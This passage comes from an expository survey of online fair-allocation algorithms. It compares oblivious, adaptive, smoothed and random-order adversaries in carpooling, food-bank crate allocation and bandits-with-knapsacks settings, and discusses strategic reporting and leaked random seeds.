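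If the adversary has to fix the whole schedule in advance, a randomized algorithm can keep every imbalance to order (log T)^(1/3) with high probability. Lei (2026) proved this in *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary*, confirming a conjecture by Kulkarni and colleagues. Earlier randomized algorithms had achieved log T and then √(log T). The new algorithm has two properties:

- After each ride, the driver's imbalance exceeds the passenger's by at most 29. As with the greedy rule, a large imbalance D therefore requires a group of at most about D people whose imbalances add up to order D².
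- At any fixed time, the imbalances are no more spread out than a normal distribution with constant variance. A total of order D² for such a group is then about D^(3/2) standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about e^(−D³), ignoring constants in the exponent.

The proof traces a large imbalance back through the schedule to find the group. Who drove is unknown, so the proof considers every possible group, of which there are at most about T·e^(D²), again ignoring constants in the exponent. For D well above (log T)^(1/3), there are too few groups to offset the tiny probability for each one. An adaptive adversary could make the schedule depend on who drove, so there would no longer be a single fixed list of groups to check.

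In the proof of the matching lower bound, the adversary guesses the drivers in short blocks of rides, as in the proof of the √(log T) bound for discrepancy. Each block has order log T rides among a new set of people. If the adversary guesses every driver in one block correctly, it forces an imbalance of order (log T)^(1/3).

Lei settles how the imbalance grows, but the constants in the bound are large. For a million rides, the theorem guarantees imbalances below 300 with 99% probability, while Aden-Ali's discrepancy algorithm keeps them below about 35. Lei's bound is better only when the number of rides has more than 4,700 digits. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve Lei's bound.

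### Helping the worst-off agent

In max-min allocation, goods arrive one at a time, as in the food-bank model, and the algorithm tries to maximize the lowest value any agent receives. Kawase and Sumita (2021), in *Online Max-min Fair Allocation*, compare this value with the best achievable in hindsight. When the hindsight value is large, the best fraction of it that an algorithm can guarantee is 1/n against either adversary.

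A pair of lists shows why a non-adaptive adversary is strong enough. Suppose 10,000 crates arrive, each worth 1 to both Ana and Bea, followed by another 10,000 that only one of them wants. In hindsight, the food bank should give the first 10,000 to the pantry that doesn't want the later ones, so that both end up with 10,000, but it doesn't know which pantry that is when the first crates arrive. Under any algorithm, one of the two receives at most 5,000 of the first crates in expectation. The adversary can work out which one by reading the algorithm, and it chooses the list in which the later crates are worthless to that pantry. With n agents, the same construction leaves one of them with an expected 1/n of the optimum.

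Uniform random allocation achieves this fraction even against an adaptive adversary. On the example, an adversary who watches the first 10,000 coin flips can pick the pantry that received fewer crates, but this lowers the worst-off pantry's average only from 5,000 to about 4,960. Kawase and Sumita prove that if the hindsight optimum has an expected value of Opt, the worst-off agent expects at least

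Opt/n − O(√(Opt · log Opt)).

The classical theorem on adaptive offline adversaries then implies that some deterministic algorithm does as well. Kawase and Sumita also found a fast one, which groups goods into types so that each agent values all goods of a type nearly equally. For two agents, it is enough to alternate between them separately within each type. With more agents, the algorithm offers each good first to the agent who values it least, and she accepts only after declining n − 1 goods of the same type.

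The loss comes from uncertainty about future goods. If the goods are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Kawase and Sumita's algorithm gets close to the full optimum as that optimum grows, even when the distribution is unknown.

A gap still remains in the smaller term. Kawase and Sumita show that every deterministic algorithm must sometimes fall short of Opt/n by nearly √Opt, and that an adaptive adversary can force the same shortfall on randomized algorithms. On a fixed list with constant n, the low-envy algorithm of Halpern and colleagues leaves every agent at most order √(log T) below her proportional share. That share is at least Opt/n, so the shortfall from Opt/n is also at most order √(log T).

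A gap also appears when the optimum is small. Suppose both pantries want the first crate and only one wants the second. An adaptive adversary makes the second crate useful only to whoever got the first, so the other pantry gets nothing, although each could have had one. If the list is fixed in advance, assigning the first crate by coin flip avoids this half the time. If the guarantee must hold for every list, however short, deterministic algorithms can't guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum. Randomized ones can guarantee a fraction of 1/n^(Θ(n)), which is tiny for large n. If all agents have identical values, the best fractions are 1/n for deterministic algorithms and about 1/√n for randomized ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

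### Learning under a budget

A seller with limited stock might try a different price for each customer and see only whether that customer buys. This is an example of the bandits with knapsacks problem, in which an algorithm chooses an action in each of T rounds, receives a reward and uses up part of a budget. The algorithm sees only the outcome of the action it chose, and it earns nothing more once the budget runs out.

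In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) study outcomes that an adversary fixes in advance. Their benchmark is the best fixed distribution, the mix of actions that would have earned the most if used in every round. With a fixed number of resources, their algorithm's reward is within a factor of order log T of this benchmark, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

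One of their examples has 1,000 rounds, when scaled to that length, and a budget of 500 purchases. Each purchase earns 0.5 in the first half. In the second half, it earns either 1 in every round or nothing:

| Second half | Best fixed distribution | Algorithm that makes 400 purchases in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Always buy: 250 | 200 |
| Worth 1 per purchase | Buy half the time: 375 | 300 |

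The benchmark is 1.25 times the algorithm's reward in both cases. Buying more in the first half would worsen the ratio in the second case, and buying less would worsen it in the first. For the log T bound, the rewards rise over many phases and may drop to zero after any of them. As in max-min allocation, the adversary needs to know only the algorithm's average behaviour, so it doesn't have to observe the algorithm's decisions as they are made.

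Later work improved the guarantee. *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks* (Kesselheim and Singla, 2020) reduced the factor for d resources from order d·log T to order log d·log T, which is optimal. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) gives a factor of 1/ρ, apart from lower-order terms, when the budget is a fixed fraction ρ of the number of rounds. In the example, this factor is 2, compared with the lower bound of 1.25. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) avoids a constant-factor loss by comparing the algorithm only with strategies that pace their spending.

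If outcomes can depend on past choices, the benchmark becomes ambiguous. Suppose, ignoring the budget, that a seller can charge a high or a low price. If she starts with the high price, all customers leave and every later reward is 0, but if she starts with the low price, every later reward is 1 at either price.

The usual measure is regret, the total reward of the best single action minus the algorithm's total reward. Immorlica and colleagues calculate it from the rewards that the adversary actually chose. By this measure, a seller who starts with the high price has regret of at most 1, because the later rewards are zero for both prices. But if she had charged the low price from the start, she would have earned 999 in the remaining 999 rounds. The two comparisons give the same result when the adversary fixes its list of rewards in advance.

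Standard algorithms keep regret in this narrow sense to order √(KT·log(T/δ)) for K actions, even against an adaptive adversary. This bound is as good as the one for a fixed list, but it no longer shows that the seller did nearly as well as she could have. The guarantee is still useful inside other algorithms. Immorlica and colleagues' method runs two learning algorithms against each other, one choosing actions and the other choosing which resource's use to penalize. Each learner's rewards depend on the other's past choices, so both need a guarantee against an adaptive adversary even though the outcomes are fixed.

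We could instead measure regret against what each fixed strategy would have earned if the adversary had reacted to it. No algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the seller doesn't know whether the high or the low price will drive customers away, and her first choice may be irreversible.

With a budget, a comparison based on the outcomes that occurred can also be too harsh. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example with a single unit to sell. The first customer offers 0.01. If the seller accepts, the next customer offers 1, and if she refuses, the next offers nothing. Accepting earns 0.01 when the best choice in hindsight would have earned 1, and refusing earns nothing when 0.01 was available. No policy can earn more than 1% of the expected hindsight optimum on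 average, and a smaller first offer lowers this limit. If either sequence of offers is instead fixed in advance, a seller who flips a coin to decide whether to accept the first offer earns at least half of the optimum on average.

Wang and colleagues therefore drop the hindsight comparison and look for the policy with the highest guaranteed revenue, given the stock and the requests the adversary may send in each situation.

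In this example, the gap disappears if the seller has many units. Suppose she has 1,000, and each customer offers 0.01, 1 or nothing for one unit. She can sell at most 500 units at the low price and save the rest for customers who offer 1. This deterministic rule always earns at least half of the hindsight optimum, so watching her sales doesn't help the adversary. With a single unit, she can achieve the same balance only by flipping a coin, and an adaptive adversary sees the result before sending the next customer.

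## What lies between the two adversaries, and which one fits a real system?

Some researchers study adversaries that control only part of the input and leave the rest to chance. The table describes three of these models.

| Model | What the adversary chooses | What chance decides | Does the adversary see past recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed adaptive | A range of possible values for each good, one good at a time | The exact values within that range | Yes |
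| Random order | Every agent's value for every good, in advance | The order of arrival | No |
| Independent values | One probability distribution | Every agent's value for every good | No |

The last two adversaries are weaker than the non-adaptive one. If an algorithm is fair with 99% probability on every fixed list, it is fair with at least that probability on a randomly drawn or shuffled list. The smoothed adversary is harder to rank, because it sees who received the earlier goods but can't choose the next good exactly.

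### When each good has some randomness of its own

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an adversary that chooses a probability distribution for each input after seeing the past. A number σ limits how precisely the adversary can target an input, because the distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a uniform draw. Suppose σ = 0.1, and a crate's values to Ana and Bea are a point in a unit square. The adversary can confine this point to any region that covers at least a tenth of the square.

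Proofs for independent inputs don't apply directly, because the adversary's choices depend on the past. Haghtalab and colleagues get around this with a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that one can stand in for the other. In the simplest case, the adversary picks a region S that covers a fraction σ of the possible inputs. The coupling then works as follows:

1. Draw k points uniformly from the whole range, ignoring S.
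2. If any of them land in S, choose one of those at random as the adversary's input.
3. If none do, draw the input from S separately.

The input is uniform on S, as the adversary wanted. But the k points don't depend on S, so they are independent of everything that has happened so far. With σ = 0.1 and k = 200, the probability that none of them lands in S is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. Over 10,000 rounds, the adversary's inputs are therefore almost certain to all be among 2 million independent uniform points.

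This helps whenever extra points can only make things worse. In the colouring example, an adaptive adversary squeezed its points into an ever smaller gap between red and blue. Among 2 million uniform points between 0 and 1, any interval of length 0.0001 is very unlikely to contain more than 300. The smoothed adversary's 10,000 points are almost certainly a subset of these, so it is also very unlikely to get more than 300 of them into such an interval.

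Discrepancy doesn't have this property, because extra vectors can cancel earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues instead apply the coupling to the inner product w·v of the current total w and the next vector v. Their algorithm adds or subtracts each vector to keep a potential function low. When the potential is low, few vectors in the unit ball have a large inner product with w, so a set of k uniform vectors is unlikely to contain one. The adversary's vector is almost certainly in such a set, so it is also unlikely to have a large inner product with w.

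They also assume that the distributions are isotropic, meaning that the average of (w·v)² doesn't depend on the direction of w. The adversary then can't keep sending vectors nearly perpendicular to w, as it does in Spencer's game. No inner product is likely to be very large, so the average can't come from a few rare vectors, and choosing the right sign regularly pulls the total back. In n dimensions, the discrepancy is of order log²(nT/σ) with high probability, apart from smaller factors. The algorithm is deterministic, because the randomness in the vectors is enough.

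Without isotropy, smoothness doesn't guarantee such a low bound, because the adversary can draw v from a thin slice of the ball whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to w. A slice covering about 1/(20n²T²) of the ball can force a discrepancy of order √(T/n), even though log(1/σ) is then only of order log(nT).

The theorem doesn't cover crates, since vectors with no negative coordinates can't be both smooth and isotropic. Its constants are also so large that it gives no useful bound for a million vectors. For two pantries, though, a simpler argument works when σ isn't tiny. If the food bank always chooses the recipient that leaves w shorter than the other would, each crate adds at most 2 to the squared length of w and subtracts 2|w·v|. Whatever region the adversary chooses, |w·v| averages at least σ|w|/(4√2). Since the squared length can't become negative, the length of w averages at most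 4√2/σ over the whole run. Envy can't exceed this length, so for σ = 0.1 it averages at most 57, however many crates arrive.

Proportionality also becomes possible again. With σ = 0.1, each crate is worth at least 0.05 to Ana on average, so a million crates are worth at least about 50,000 to her. The deterministic potential rule keeps her envy below 1,180, which leaves her with at least about 97% of her proportional share. The adversary of Neoh and Teh needs goods whose values differ by enormous factors, but a smoothed adversary can't make almost every good nearly worthless. Smoothing is a strong restriction, however, because no smooth distribution allows for a pantry that has no use for 99 crates out of 100 and values them all at exactly 0.

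### Constant envy when values are independent

Halpern and colleagues consider an adversary that picks one distribution over values between 0 and 1, from which every agent's value for every good is drawn independently. For any positive integer c, their algorithm keeps envy at most c + 1 with probability 1 − O(T^(−c/2)). The hidden constant depends on the number of agents but not on the distribution.

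Giving each good to whoever values it most isn't enough to keep envy low. Suppose two pantries' values for each crate are spread evenly between 0.999 and 1. After 10,000 crates, one pantry is about 80 crates ahead on average, the same as if coin flips had decided who got each crate. Each pantry slightly prefers the crates it received, but this preference adds up to less than 2, so the pantry with fewer crates still has envy of about 78.

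Older results avoid this problem by fixing the distribution while T grows. After a billion crates from the same distribution, the slight preference adds up to about 167,000, more than five times the standard deviation of the difference in crates, so envy is very unlikely. *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations* (2023) describes a 2014 result of this kind: giving each good to whoever values it most eliminates envy with high probability once there are on the order of n log n goods. But the number of goods needed depends on the distribution, and 10,000 aren't enough here. The guarantee from Halpern and colleagues holds even if the adversary chooses the distribution with T in mind.

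Their algorithm gives most of the goods to whoever values them most and uses the last ones to reduce envy. With two pantries, each of the last √T · log T crates goes to whichever pantry currently envies more. In the example, these are the last 922 crates, more than enough to make up for a lead of 80. The same rule fails badly against an adaptive adversary, but it works here because a crate's values don't depend on which pantry is about to receive it.

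Repairs are harder with more pantries. If Ana envies Bea, Bea envies Cal and Cal envies Ana, giving a crate to any of them increases someone else's envy. The first phase can't end with such a cycle, because passing the bundles around it would raise the total value, which is already as high as possible. Cycles could still form during the repairs. A longer first phase keeps the total envy around any such cycle low but leaves more envy to repair, so the algorithm has to balance the two.

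The repairs also make each state depend on earlier ones, which complicates the proof. But the algorithm ignores the current crate's values when it chooses a recipient in this phase. Halpern and colleagues can therefore imagine that each pantry has its own pile of crates, drawn in advance, and takes the next one on each turn. A pantry's holdings then depend only on how many crates it has taken, not when.

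Discrepancy can't stay constant even with independent values. Somewhere in a long list of T vectors, a run of them will happen to be nearly perpendicular to the running total, which forces a discrepancy of order at least √(log T/log log T).

The algorithm needs to know T, and the repair phase for n pantries takes n(n − 1)/2 times √T · log T crates. With ten pantries, that exceeds the total number of crates unless T is at least about 330,000. Independence is also unrealistic if every pantry wants the same truckload of baby formula. Zeng and Psomas study random item types, which allow such agreement, but they keep the distribution fixed as T grows.

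### Goods in random order

In the random-order model, the adversary chooses all the goods, but they arrive in random order. This removes the difficulty in the earlier max-min example, where 10,000 crates that both pantries want come before another 10,000 that only one of them wants. The food bank can now tell from the first hundred crates which pantry wants the crates that the other doesn't, and it can give most of the shared crates to the other pantry.

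Cohen and Agmon (2024), in *Near-Optimal Online Resource Allocation in the Random-Order Model*, measure welfare by a generalized mean,

((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p)/n)^(1/p),

where u_i is the value agent i receives. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to agents who have little. As p approaches 0, the mean approaches the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and as p falls towards −∞, it approaches the value of the worst-off agent.

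For divisible goods, Cohen and Agmon achieve a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum for any p above 1, provided the optimum is at least of order p(1 − n^(−1/p))/ε². They prove a similar result for p below −1 under further conditions. This second result matters more for fairness, since a mean with p above 1 increases more when goods go to agents who already have a lot. They leave open the range from −1 to 1, which includes Nash welfare. If the optimum is too small, no algorithm can get close to it, even when the goods arrive in random order.

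The method is greedy, but it uses a smoothed version of the mean so that a single good doesn't change the target abruptly. Shuffled goods aren't independent, because a good that has already arrived can't arrive again, so the method restarts halfway through to limit the effect of this dependence. For indivisible goods, randomized rounding preserves the guarantee when there are enough agents.

### Outside demand and feedback

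Cohen and colleagues argue that the non-adaptive model fits a computing cluster that shares spare processors among machine-learning teams. Processors become free when other workloads finish, regardless of which team received the last block. Ride requests likewise come from people who need to travel. This demand can follow any pattern, even an unpredictable one, but it can't depend on the platform's coin flips. Cohen and colleagues consider the adaptive model a better fit when a recommender system's past choices affect later demand. For example, listeners who hear Ana's song may follow her, which makes their later visits more valuable to her than to Bea.

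Even when past allocations don't affect which goods arrive or when, they can change how much agents value those goods. A driver who has just taken someone to the airport gains less from a request in the city centre. A team that has had extra processors all week may have finished its training run and have less use for more. The non-adaptive model requires the whole table of values to be fixed in advance, not just the arrival times.

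Such feedback can also make fair allocation easier. If teams want less capacity after receiving a lot, the others become easier to satisfy. An adaptive adversary always reacts in the most harmful way, often with carefully calculated values, and Halpern and colleagues suggest that this may be too pessimistic for many applications. But if exposure makes later exposure more valuable to the same musician, feedback can widen an early lead that came from luck. A guarantee for fixed lists doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that earlier allocations don't affect later values.

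### Strategic reports, timing and leaked seeds

Agents can also create feedback deliberately by misreporting their values. Under the self-balancing walk, a pantry's claim to a crate is its reported value multiplied by its current envy. Suppose Ana values her own bundle at 10 more than Bea's, Bea envies Ana by 10, and both value the next crate at 1. With a million crates and the constant used earlier, Ana's chance of getting it is 38%. If she reports a value of 0, her chance rises to 44%. When she is behind, she gains by overstating her value. Her best report therefore depends on who received the earlier crates, so the list of reported values is no longer fixed.

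Choo and colleagues note that uniform random allocation ignores reports, so nobody can gain by lying. *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities* characterizes other online mechanisms with this property. Some kinds of feedback are still possible when reports are truthful. For example, a team might delay a request until the rule favours it. The block strategy against uniform random allocation relies mainly on stopping at the right moment. A donor who gives up after an unfair week has the same effect, as does an auditor who looks at the results before choosing which date to audit.

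Another weak point is the seed, the starting number from which a computer typically generates its coin flips. If a food bank reuses the seed every month, or someone leaks it, others can predict the flips, and the algorithm is effectively deterministic. This is worse than facing an adaptive adversary, who doesn't know the next flip. With uniform random allocation and 10,000 crates, someone who knows the seed can make each crate worth 1 to Ana if it will go to Bea and nothing otherwise. Ana's envy is then about 5,000, compared with an average of about 80 against an adaptive adversary. Revealing the seed after the last crate does no harm if the food bank never uses it again, and it lets outsiders check the draws.

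### When the designer doesn't know which model applies

Real arrivals range from steady to strongly changing patterns (*Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, 2026). An algorithm designed for one kind of input may do badly on another, which motivates *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024). *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (Yang, Liao and Kroer, 2024) studies PACE, a rule that accounts for how much each agent has received so far. Earlier work proved guarantees for PACE on random inputs, including ones whose distribution changes over time. Yang and colleagues add bounds for the case where an adversary chooses the goods within certain limits. These bounds cover Nash welfare and the ratio of an agent's value for another's bundle to her value for her own.

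For envy, a food bank can combine an algorithm for fixed lists with one for adaptive adversaries. With two pantries and a million crates, it can start with Aden-Ali's algorithm and, if envy ever exceeds about 34, switch to the deterministic potential rule for the remaining crates. On any fixed list, it switches in at most 1% of runs. Against an adaptive adversary, the envy from the two stages adds up to at most about 1,215, compared with 1,180 for the potential rule alone.

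Neoh and Teh's result rules out a comparable fallback for PROP1 unless the food bank has a further advantage, such as knowing each pantry's highest value in advance.
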